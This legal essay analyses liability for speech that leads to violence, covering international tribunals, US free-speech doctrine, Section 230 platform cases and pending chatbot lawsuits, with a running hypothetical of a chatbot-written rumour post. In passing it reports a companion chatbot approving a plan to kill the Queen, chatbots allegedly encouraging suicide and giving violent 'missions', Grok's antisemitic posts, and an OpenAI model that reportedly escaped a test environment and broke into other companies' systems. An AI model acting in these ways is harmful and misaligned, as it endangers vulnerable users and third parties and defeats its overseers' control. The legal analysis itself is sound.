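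The ICTR's *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007), a summary that the presiding judge read out in court, goes through the convictions one by one. The main results were:

| Defendant | Main convictions reversed | Main convictions upheld | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahimana | Instigating genocide through RTLM; inciting it personally | Failing to prevent or punish incitement by RTLM staff | Life, cut to 30 years |
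| Barayagwiza | Genocide through RTLM; incitement | Instigating genocide by militia at roadblocks | 35 years, cut to 32 |
| Ngeze | Instigating genocide through *Kangura*; ordering it | Incitement through *Kangura*; aiding genocide at roadblocks | Life, cut to 35 years |

Nahimana's remaining incitement conviction was for what journalists broadcast. He had the power to stop them, knew or had reason to know what they were broadcasting, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Barayagwiza avoided conviction on the same charge because the prosecutor had proved his control over the staff only for the period before 6 April, when the broadcasts did not amount to incitement. This basis for liability does not easily extend to an AI company for what its model writes, because a superior is liable only for a subordinate's crime, and a chatbot is not a person who can commit one.

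### Streicher and Šešelj

Nahimana and Ngeze argued that only an explicit call for extermination could be incitement, and cited the Nuremberg trial of 1945–46. Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, had called in print for the extermination of the Jews while it was under way. The Nuremberg judges convicted him of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to death. They acquitted Hans Fritzsche, a radio commentator who had blamed Jews for the war. The ICTR's judges were not persuaded by the comparison. Incitement to genocide did not yet exist as a crime in 1946, and the Nuremberg court acquitted Fritzsche because it was not satisfied that he intended to provoke atrocities, not because his language was too indirect.

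Neither Nuremberg verdict depended on tracing a killing to a reader or listener, but the case of Vojislav Šešelj, a Serbian nationalist politician, required that kind of proof because the charge was instigation. In May 1992 he told a crowd in Hrtkovci, a village in northern Serbia, that there was no room there for Croats. Threats and harassment followed, and many Croats left. Trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted him in 2016. In 2018, appeal judges convicted him of instigating deportation and persecution. They cited his influence over the crowd and the close resemblance between what he had urged and what people, including some of his listeners, then did. They left his acquittals over other speeches in place. His ten-year sentence was shorter than the time he had already spent in custody.

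The judges knew from the Hrtkovci evidence when Šešelj had spoken, who had listened and what some of those listeners did next. This link between speech and act was missing for Shamukiga and Kabaka. When strangers share a post online, its timing is usually better recorded than its effect on any one reader.

### The American test

American law protects far more speech than the laws of most other countries do. In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television crew to a rally and spoke of possible "revengeance" against the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

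Later cases made the imminence requirement a serious obstacle. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court reversed the conviction of an anti-war protester who had talked of taking the street "later". In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi sued over a civil-rights boycott whose leader had warned that violators would have their necks broken. The Court refused to hold him liable for his speeches, noting that the violence had come weeks or months afterwards. Delay also weakened the case against RTLM, because it cast doubt on whether the broadcasts had caused the killing. Under *Brandenburg*, however, delay can leave words protected even if they did cause violence.

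American courts judge whether speech was likely to produce violence as of the moment it was spoken, so a prosecutor need not show that anyone acted on it. A victim who sues must also prove that the speech caused the harm.

The hostel post would almost certainly be protected under *Brandenburg*, because it repeated a rumour and asked nobody to do anything. If the user had told followers to meet at the hostel within the hour and drive the migrants out, a prosecutor would have a credible case against the user.

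English law is stricter. In July 2024, after a fatal attack on children in Southport, Lucy Connolly posted that people could set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers for all she cared. She pleaded guilty to publishing material intended to stir up racial hatred and received 31 months in prison. The prosecution did not need to connect her post to any fire. But that offence covers only threatening, abusive or insulting material, so the chatbot's neutral tone in describing the hostel rumour might make the user harder to prosecute.

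### Instructions for a crime

*Brandenburg* protects people who argue for violence, but not necessarily those who explain how to commit it. In 1993 a hired killer, James Perry, murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. He had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the suit go ahead. It reasoned that publishing a detailed manual could be aiding and abetting, which the First Amendment doesn't protect merely because the help comes in words. On that theory, the violence didn't have to be imminent. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial.

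The case is a weaker precedent because Paladin made an extraordinary concession to get an early ruling on the First Amendment. It accepted that it had intended the book to help criminals and had known that some would use it. The court thought a jury could also have inferred this from the book and its marketing. But it warned that the Constitution might require proof of real intent, so that publishers of useful information would not be liable just because they could foresee misuse.

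Minnesota's highest court made a similar distinction in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which concerned a man who sought out suicidal people online. State law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide. The court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging but upheld the ban on assisting, and accepted that words alone could be assistance. The distinction matters for the families suing OpenAI because they allege both practical information and encouragement. If judges applied it to civil claims, the allegations about information would better withstand a constitutional challenge, but they are also the most open to the defence that the information was available elsewhere.

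### When a model writes the words

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a Replika companion chatbot about his purpose, and it had replied, "That's very wise." An English court sentenced him to nine years in 2023. If a friend had sent that reply, prosecutors could have asked whether the friend meant to encourage him, but this reply had no human sender to question.

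The user's intent is usually the easiest to prove. Someone who asks a chatbot for a call to violence and publishes it is responsible for the words, much like a politician who reads out a speechwriter's draft. The prompts may also help the prosecutor prove intent. If the user of the hostel chatbot had asked for a post that would "get people down there tonight", that request would be better evidence than the post itself.

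The developer's intent is much harder to establish. As in Mexico's suit against the gun makers, knowing that some customers are violent does not prove a desire for them to succeed. Even the lower standard for instigation requires awareness that a crime is substantially likely. A company that trained and advertised a model for producing calls to violence would be closer to Paladin's position.

A private reply also isn't public incitement. In the Media case, the appeal judges held that Barayagwiza's supervision of roadblocks could not be public incitement because only the people manning them received the message, though it could still be instigation. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's reply to one user would have to come under instigation, solicitation or aiding and abetting. The boundary is less clear if a model gives the same violent answer to everyone who asks, because each conversation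 is private but together they could reach more people than a newspaper. Posts that an agent publishes itself would meet the publicity requirement, but the difficulty about intent would remain.

A chatbot can tailor its help to one user, so its reply may look more like aid than advocacy. Even the murder manual *Hit Man* gave every reader the same instructions. The *Brandenburg* test was designed for speeches and pamphlets, and it fits poorly with a conversation that might last for weeks before any crime.

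Yet tailoring also makes intent harder to prove. Paladin's staff could read every instruction they sold, but the more closely a chatbot's reply fits one user's plan, the less likely anyone at the AI company is to have seen or imagined it. The main exception is a conversation that employees have reviewed, so OpenAI's decision to ban the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account could matter to proving intent as well as to the duty to warn.

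### Free-speech arguments over chatbots

Most of the pending suits don't depend on intent, but developers can argue that the First Amendment limits such claims when the alleged danger comes from words. Tone bases this argument on *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court held that a damages award for speech is an exercise of state power. He fears that if developers are liable for any answer that later leads to harm, they will block whole subjects, because they can't check each answer the way a newspaper can check an article.

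American courts have often rejected comparable claims. Tone recounts suits that blamed suicides on the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, an Ozzy Osbourne song and the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. In the Netflix case, the family tried to focus on the recommendation algorithm, but the judge said that "without the content, there would be no claim". Tone also compares a chatbot to a stranger giving advice. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a man was not liable for taunting a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where the visitor drowned.

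These precedents are less helpful to developers than they seem. The court in *Yania* relied on the visitor being an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties", which does not describe a teenager in crisis or a man with delusions. Osbourne's song was the same for every listener, whereas a chatbot's replies depend on what each user writes. No employee can read every reply, but developers run automated checks on conversations, and a court could ask whether those checks were adequate.

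Plaintiffs argue that some chatbots do far more than provide information. A father suing Google over his son's suicide alleges that its Gemini model gave the son violent "missions" tied to "real companies, real coordinates, and real infrastructure". Tone accepts that courts distinguish general advice from informed collaboration, such as coaching someone through the robbery of a particular bank. He doubts that many developers know enough about individual users to be collaborators. He also points out that the Supreme Court rejected an aiding-and-abetting claim against Twitter based on the company's failure to stop terrorists from using the site.

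Scholars also disagree about whether a model's output is protected speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it often is, mainly because users have a right to receive information and to use the software to create their own speech. Peter Salib disagreed in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that nobody intends to communicate what the model writes. In the Setzer case, Judge Conway declined at an early stage to hold that Character.AI's output was speech.

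Listeners' rights are a good reason to protect most answers. But *Brandenburg* removes protection only when the speaker intends violence. Applied unchanged to model output that counts as speech, it would oddly protect even a direct call for an immediate attack, as long as nobody intended violence. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the developer was careless about a specific and serious danger, while still protecting general information and opinion. That would be a new rule, not an application of *Brandenburg* or *Rice*.

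The argument weakens when an AI agent acts. Tone gives the example of an OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, and agrees that ordinary tort law can deal with such conduct. The same model may both write text and take actions, as an agent does when it writes and publishes the hostel post, so judges would have to decide which of the two a claim is about.

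### Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia

The largest claims about online speech and mass violence concern Facebook's role in Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It called the company's response "slow and ineffective". The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had earlier told reporters that social media played a "determining role". The written report was more cautious and called for a thorough, independent examination of the extent to which posts had led to violence.

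Two Rohingya women sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in California on behalf of a proposed class, seeking $150 billion. The Lemkin Institute's *US Court Dismisses Rohingya Hate Speech Lawsuit Against Meta* quotes their claim that Facebook had been "a substantial cause" of the genocide. According to Crowell (2026), they also alleged that Meta had arranged for phone companies to preload the app and had adjusted its algorithm to boost "toxic posts" for advertising revenue. The women hoped to avoid making the case about other people's words by focusing on Meta's own conduct.

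The trial court dismissed the suit because the women had filed too late, according to Courthouse News' *Meta faces appeal of $150 billion hate speech lawsuit*. On 28 April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, holding that the claims were barred by Section 230, the US statute that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what others post (Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026)). The court also rejected the women's request to apply foreign law in place of Section 230 (internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument*). The women then asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley (2026), in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). The court does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026, and no American judge has decided whether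 Facebook helped cause the violence.

A case in Kenya may get further. It concerns the war in northern Ethiopia from November 2020 to November 2022. Meareg Amare Abrha, a Tigrayan, was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. In October 2021 Facebook posts identified and accused him, and in early November gunmen shot him dead outside his home. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he reported the posts and that Facebook replied only after the killing. He brought the case with Fisseha Tekle, a human-rights researcher who had also faced threats, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation.

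They argue that Facebook's recommendation system promoted hatred and incitement, and want a restitution fund of about $2.4 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. They also want a formal apology for the professor's death (Scoop's *Addressing Hate Speech And Incitement*). Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered in the country. The High Court rejected that argument on 3 April 2025 (The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025)). It also certified the case for a bench of several judges because it raised new legal questions, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). The court does not appear to have ruled on Meta's liability by early December 2026.

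Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment applies in Kenya, and the country's constitution expressly excludes incitement to violence and hate speech from freedom of expression. The claim about the professor is also far more specific than the one about Myanmar. The posts singled out one man, much as RTLM named individuals, and he died about three weeks later. The ICTR's judges would have wanted evidence that the gunmen had seen the posts. A civil court can accept weaker proof, but to hold Meta liable for recommending the posts, it would also need to know whether the gunmen, or whoever sent them, would have seen the posts without the algorithm.

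## Platform rulings: when an algorithm spreads the content

American judges rarely consider what difference an algorithm's recommendation made, because Section 230 often ends the case first. Immunity and causation are separate questions, though courts often conflate them. A platform can be immune for harm it plainly helped cause, as the Rohingya women's suit against Meta might have shown if it had gone further.

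The two answers could easily differ for the hostel post. The platform's engineers might show by experiment that recommendations added 120 people to the crowd, which is better causal evidence than the worker is likely to have against the chatbot's developer. But in most American courts, the claim against the platform would probably fail even with that evidence, because users supplied the post.

### What Section 230 covers

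Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 in response to a New York defamation case. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a judge treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages because it screened and edited some of them. If Prodigy had left the messages alone, it would have been liable only for those it knew to be defamatory. Section 230 removed this penalty for moderating. Under it, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

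Judge Keenan (2025), in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc*, sets out what a company must show to be immune:

1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service", such as a website or an app.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Someone else provided that information.

Most disputes are about the second or third requirement. A company is not immune just because someone else's words are part of the causal chain. Keenan contrasts a suit against Amazon over a defective product with one against America Online over defamatory messages that it was slow to remove. Amazon had published another company's words to market the product, but the claim concerned the product itself, so Section 230 did not apply. The claim against America Online was entirely about publishing, so it failed.

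A federal appeals court applied the same distinction in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), another suit over Snapchat's Speed Filter. It let the case proceed because Snap had made the filter itself and the claim did not depend on what anyone's messages contained. The court added that the plaintiffs could not have held Snap liable for showing users other people's videos of dangerous driving.

### Whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech

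A recommendation is harder to classify than a speed filter, because the platform chooses what to show but users supply it. The Supreme Court considered a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large platforms moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expressive activity, which the First Amendment protects. She left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the protection would still apply if a company let an AI tool decide which posts were hateful, since perhaps no human would then have made an expressive choice.

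Within two months, a federal appeals court used *Moody* against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" after TikTok's algorithm put a video of it on her For You Page. The court reasoned that if a recommendation is TikTok's own expression, it is not information provided by someone else, so Section 230 does not apply. The court suggested that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

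The court in *Anderson* did not decide whether TikTok caused Nylah's death. Causation would have been easier to prove than in the shooting cases, since the video showed the act she copied. TikTok could still have argued that she would have learned of the challenge from another app or a friend.

Other courts have refused to follow *Anderson*. Keenan compared Facebook's algorithm to newspaper editors, who also want to hold readers' attention when they choose the front page but are still publishers. In July 2025, a New York appeals court rejected *Anderson* in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, a suit over a mass shooting in Buffalo. Presiding Justice Lindley (2025), writing for the majority, warned that *Anderson* would make platforms liable for every defamatory post their algorithms recommended. He called the platforms' position "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", because Section 230 protects them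 if a recommended post is someone else's content, and the First Amendment protects them if the recommendation is their own speech.

Justice Nowak, dissenting, replied that *Moody* concerned governments forcing companies to carry speech, which is very different from injured people suing over a defective product. He argued that under the majority's reasoning, nobody could be liable for failing to warn of a danger, because a warning is speech too. Another weakness in the majority's argument is that the First Amendment usually protects speakers less than Section 230 protects platforms. A newspaper can be liable for its own defamatory article if the plaintiff proves enough fault, so treating recommendations as the platform's speech would not automatically end every claim.

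In *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, proposed a middle position to New York's highest court. Platforms would be immune for recommending content unless they materially contributed to the alleged illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech. They could still be sued over design decisions that can be separated from publishing. Under this approach, the platform that recommended the hostel post would probably be immune, because the worker's complaint is that it amplified the post.

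### How closely help must be tied to an attack

Even when a platform has no immunity, a plaintiff still has to prove the claim. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is the leading decision on how closely a platform must be connected to an attack to be liable for aiding the attacker. An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on New Year's Day 2017. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US statute that lets victims of international terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to it. They alleged that the companies knew Islamic State was recruiting and raising money on their services, and that their algorithms recommended its posts to people likely to be interested.

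The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas's opinion drew on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar murdered a man who surprised him during a break-in. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, had for years kept his accounts and helped sell stolen goods. A federal appeals court held her liable for the killing although she had not known about that burglary. A defendant can therefore be liable without having helped with the particular crime, but Thomas reasoned that the weaker the link between the help and the crime, the more a plaintiff must show that the defendant consciously took part in the wrongdoing.

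The family's complaint was weak on both counts. It did not allege that Islamic State had used the platforms to plan the nightclub attack, or that the gunman had ever used them. The companies had given Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and their algorithms matched its posts to users as they did any other content. The Court treated the companies' failure to remove the group as inaction, and saw no general duty to cut off customers who use a service for crime.

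The worker at the hostel could show a much closer tie, because the post named the hostel and a crowd then went there. The worker would still be unable to show conscious participation, since an algorithm recommended the post and nobody at the platform wanted a riot. But *Taamneh* governs claims of aiding and abetting, so the worker could avoid having to show conscious participation by suing for negligence.

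The Court narrowed another form of secondary liability, meaning liability for someone else's wrong, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (March 2026). Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. The Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it, but knowledge alone isn't enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that the majority had unnecessarily ruled out other grounds for liability, such as ordinary aiding and abetting.

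*Cox* changes copyright law directly and other law only by analogy. Together, *Cox*, *Taamneh* and the Mexican gun case make it harder to argue that a company is responsible for its customers' wrongs merely because it knew of them and kept serving those customers. AI developers will surely cite *Cox*, but the company in that case only carried its customers' data, while a chatbot generates its replies. Most of the suits against OpenAI also allege that the company's own product was defective or that its conduct was careless.

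### The facts missing from *M.P. v. Meta*

In June 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine people at Mother Emanuel AME Church in Charleston, South Carolina. One of them was the pastor, Clementa Pinckney. His daughter, identified as M.P., was at the church and later sued Facebook. She alleged that its algorithm promoted racist content to keep users engaged, and that this content had helped radicalise Roof.

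A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her suit in February 2025. It held that Section 230 barred her claims under South Carolina law, and added that they would have failed anyway because she had not plausibly alleged proximate cause, which in that state requires the injury to be a "natural and probable consequence" of the defendant's conduct. Judge Keenan found only three specific allegations about Roof and Facebook: that he had seen extremist content there, joined extremist groups, and put white supremacist symbols in his profile picture shortly before the murders.

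M.P. did not allege how much time Roof had spent on Facebook or how he had become radicalised there, and she offered no facts linking his use of it to the killings. Her complaint dated the start of his radicalisation to a Google search in 2012, which had led him to a white nationalist group's website. Her best argument was that Facebook steered people into extremist groups, but the majority noted that she had not alleged that Roof joined any group because Facebook recommended it.

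Judge Rushing, who dissented in part, read the complaint more generously than the majority. She thought Facebook's suggestion of a group to join was Facebook's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. She also considered causation a "much closer" question than the majority did and would have sent it back to the trial court. In her view, M.P. had probably alleged enough to reach discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence.

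Rushing cited M.P.'s allegation that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times users joined extremist groups. That figure is an average over many users, some of whom would have found the groups anyway, so it may not show that a recommendation probably led Roof to any group he joined. It also covers only one link in the causal chain. If there were a 64% chance that a recommendation brought Roof into a group, and a 75% chance that he would not have killed without the group, the chance that both were true would be 48%, just below the civil standard of more likely than not.

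At the start of a case, however, a plaintiff needs to show only that her claim is plausible, not that it is probably true. That makes Rushing's position on causation persuasive. The majority faulted M.P. for lacking details that discovery might have supplied, since Facebook had the best records of how long Roof spent on the site and what it recommended to him. The majority's best answer is that she gave the court little reason to think those records would connect Facebook to the murders.

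### Addiction and murder in *Patterson v. Meta*

The plaintiffs in the Buffalo case had far more detail about the killer. On 14 May 2022, 18-year-old Payton Gendron drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood and killed ten people. He believed the Great Replacement Theory, which holds that non-white people are deliberately replacing white populations. Survivors and victims' relatives sued the companies whose platforms he had used, including Meta, Google, Reddit, Discord, Amazon's Twitch and 4chan.

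The plaintiffs accepted that Section 230 protected the companies from liability merely for publishing the racist posts that motivated Gendron, so they argued that the platforms were defective regardless of the content they showed. They alleged that autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications sent through the night had addicted Gendron, isolated him and left him susceptible to radicalisation. A trial judge let the claims proceed in 2024, but the appeals court reversed the ruling by three votes to two.

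Lindley held that Section 230 barred the claims because they were really about content. The plaintiffs could not plausibly say that Gendron would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. Lindley added that claims about addiction alone would have failed on causation. Gendron had allegedly become violent because he was addicted to white supremacist material, not to social media in general, and his crimes were an unforeseeable intervening act that broke the causal chain.

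The comparison with cat videos tests only whether the racist posts were necessary, because it removes the posts and keeps the addictive features. To test whether the features were also necessary, a court would have to consider what would have happened if Gendron had seen the same posts without autoplay, the endless feed and notifications. If he would not have become a killer in either case, both the posts and the features were but-for causes. But the plaintiffs would have had trouble proving that the features were, because Gendron wrote that he had found his beliefs on 4chan, which has no recommendation algorithm.

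Nowak's dissent began with Gendron's words about his phone, including "I'm a literal addict". Nowak argued that the features were dangerous in themselves, that the companies could have changed them without reviewing or removing any posts, and that New York law leaves proximate cause to the jury. At this stage the court had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so he thought dismissal was premature. He did not explain in any detail how addiction leads to murder. He mainly answered the majority by saying that a jury should decide whether it had done so here.

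The plaintiffs took the case to New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. In a brief by the law firm Gupta Wessler (2026), they argued that the complaints adequately alleged proximate cause on the addiction theory, and that content could be part of the causal chain without making the platforms immune. On 23 November 2026 the court ruled against them, four to three.

In the claims against Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit, the majority relied on causation instead of Section 230. It concluded in an unsigned opinion that the attack was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed their platforms, and was "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain as a matter of law" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). The court relied on Section 230 to uphold the dismissal of the claims against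 Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, because the complaints had not specified what made those services addictive.

A footnote limits the causation ruling to the case's unusual facts, in which the platforms' features allegedly harmed the shooter rather than the plaintiffs directly. The opinion is only six paragraphs long, and Goldman, a law professor, thinks it was not meant to set an authoritative precedent.

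Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote and gave fuller reasons. She agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged wrongful design of addictive products, so four of the seven judges accepted that point. She disagreed with the dissenters on foreseeability, because Gendron had planned the attack painstakingly and she knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content proximately caused a violent crime. She also feared that if a correlation between social media use and some kind of harmful act were enough, platforms could be liable for an enormous range of users' crimes.

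The dissenters would have let the case go forward. ABC News' *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) reports that they cited Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an "addict" whose mental health had "seriously degraded". Judge Jenny Rivera argued that juries should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice that a defective platform might trigger one, according to Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026).

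Rivera has the stronger argument on whether a mass shooting can be foreseeable in general, but it is less clear that one is a foreseeable result of autoplay. Gendron admitted in court in 2023 that hatred had driven him and that he had trusted what he found online, according to ABC News. That is good evidence that the posts contributed to the attack. But Section 230 immunity kept the plaintiffs from basing liability on the posts, so they had to build their case on the features, where the causal evidence was much weaker. They therefore failed on causation partly because of the immunity rule, even though the majority did not apply that rule to the largest companies.

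### The verdict for K.G.M.

A Los Angeles jury reached the opposite result in March 2026, in a case where the injured person was the user. K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that compulsive use contributed to her anxiety, depression and distorted view of her body. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users, and found that this negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded $6 million, half of it punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The judge denied the companies' post-trial motions in June, and their appeals are pending.

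Because of Section 230, jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Their evidence of causation included her account of being online all day, records showing 16 hours on Instagram in a single day, and expert testimony on addiction. A former therapist described how closely K.G.M.'s mood followed what happened online. Internal company documents about attracting and keeping young users helped prove carelessness, but they could not show how the features had affected K.G.M.

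Meta argued, citing her medical records, that her troubles came from a turbulent home life. It said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube disputed how much she had used its service. According to its figures, she had watched an average of about one minute a day of Shorts, its feed of brief videos, since the feature began.

Meta's argument about the plaintiff's childhood did not rule out liability, because a difficult childhood and an addictive app can both be substantial factors in the same depression. YouTube's figure of a minute a day was a stronger defense, because that might be too little use to be a substantial factor. But the figure covered only Shorts, and she had used the rest of YouTube since early childhood.

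The verdict applies to one person, and appeals courts may still decide that jurors could not separate an endless feed from the videos in it. A New Mexico jury also found against Meta that week, but under a consumer-protection law that did not require proof of what had injured a particular child.

| Ruling | Person hurt | Immunity | Causation or assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taamneh* (2023) | Gunman's victim | Not decided | Too little connection or participation |
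| *Anderson* (2024) | User | None for recommendations | Not decided |
| *M.P.* (2025) | User's victim | Immune | Not plausibly alleged |
| *Patterson*, appeals court (2025) | User's victims | Immune | Addiction alone would not be enough |
| *Patterson*, highest court (2026) | User's victims | Decided for four companies only | Attack broke the chain |
| *K.G.M.* (2026) | User | Jury had to disregard content | Design was a substantial factor |

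The plaintiffs succeeded only where the user was the person hurt. That pattern is based on very few cases, but it fits the footnote in *Patterson*, and it suggests that the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* have a better chance of showing proximate cause than those in the suits over the shootings in Florida and Tumbler Ridge.

### Whether Section 230 covers AI output

A chatbot's developer cannot quite say, as a platform can, that its users wrote the harmful content. Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider, and a company is not immune for information it provides itself. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also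 said it does not cover generative AI. No American appeals court appears to have decided the point by early December 2026.

Developers can argue that some output deserves immunity because a model learns from other people's writing and responds to a user's request. On this view, a reply that quotes or faithfully summarises a web page is much like a search result. Immunity may depend on what the system added. If the user had pasted in a finished hostel post and the chatbot had only corrected the spelling, everything harmful in the post would have come from the user. In the rumour example, the worker objects to the headline and the neutral tone, which the chatbot added, so immunity seems unlikely.

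The platform would keep its own protection because someone other than the platform still provided the post. It could lose that protection if its own AI system wrote the post. When Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, the company that had built Grok owned X, so X could hardly claim that an unrelated user had written them.

The "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" argument is also less reliable for AI developers. Lindley thought that Section 230, the First Amendment or both always protect a platform. A chatbot's reply might have neither protection. Section 230 covers content provided by someone else, which might exclude a reply the model composed, and a court might decide that a reply no person meant to communicate isn't speech.

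*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, shows how such a claim can proceed. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment in its motion to dismiss and did not raise Section 230. Judge Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She also allowed product-liability claims about defects in the app, such as its alleged failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas it expressed. She recognised that the harmful conversations were part of the case, but reasoned that the alleged defects had made them possible. The Buffalo plaintiffs had wanted similar treatment for the posts Gendron read. Because Character.AI settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's approach.

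### What a transcript adds

A chat transcript can supply much of the evidence M.P. lacked, because it can show how long the user talked to the system, what the system replied and how the user's plans changed between messages. The complaint by Setzer's mother quoted messages in which the chatbot's character urged him to come home to it moments before his death. A court with such a transcript does not have to infer from averages that the user saw the harmful words, as Rushing had to with the figure for extremist groups.

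A transcript still covers only one source of influence. Roof also used Google and Gendron also used 4chan, and a chatbot user may have been reading things that never appear in the conversation. The people who most need a transcript may not have it. Adam Raine's parents could read his conversations, but shooting victims normally have to get the gunman's from the police or the company. If judges require the first complaint to include the details that were missing from M.P.'s, these plaintiffs could lose before they see the evidence.

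A transcript could also answer some of Halligan's concerns in *Patterson*. Liability based on a particular conversation before a particular crime would not cover every case in which a user later became violent. Her point about planning might even help a plaintiff. Gendron's months of preparation made his attack look like an independent decision, but if a gunman planned his attack with a chatbot, that preparation would be evidence of what the chatbot contributed.

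The worker at the hostel would benefit less, because the attacker took no part in the conversation that produced the post. The worker would still need other evidence to connect the post to the attack.

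## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers, users and platforms

Suppose the worker finds that evidence, and a jury holds the attacker, the user and the chatbot's developer liable for the injury. The jury must then divide responsibility among them. How much the worker receives depends on that division and on who can pay, since the attacker may have nothing and the developer may have billions.

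### When one party cannot pay

Under joint and several liability, the traditional common-law rule, everyone who wrongfully caused an indivisible injury owes the victim the full damages. The worker could collect the whole sum from the developer, which could then bring contribution claims to recover the others' shares. If the attacker had no money, the other defendants would absorb his share.

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, as it did in *K.G.M.* when it assigned 70% to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The plaintiff can bear a share too. A worker who had provoked the crowd might bear 10% and lose a tenth of the damages, and in many states a plaintiff who bears more than half recovers nothing. Percentages made joint and several liability look harsh, because a defendant with 1% of the fault might have to pay all the damages. Many American states have therefore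 limited it or replaced it with several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own percentage.

Say the worker's damages are $1 million, made up of $600,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $400,000 for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 60% of the responsibility to the attacker, 20% to the user and 20% to the developer, and only the developer can pay.

| Rule | Developer pays | Worker goes without |
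|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| California's mixed rule | $680,000 | $320,000 |
| Several liability | $200,000 | $800,000 |

California voters adopted the mixed rule in 1986. Defendants there are jointly liable for economic losses, but each pays only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering.

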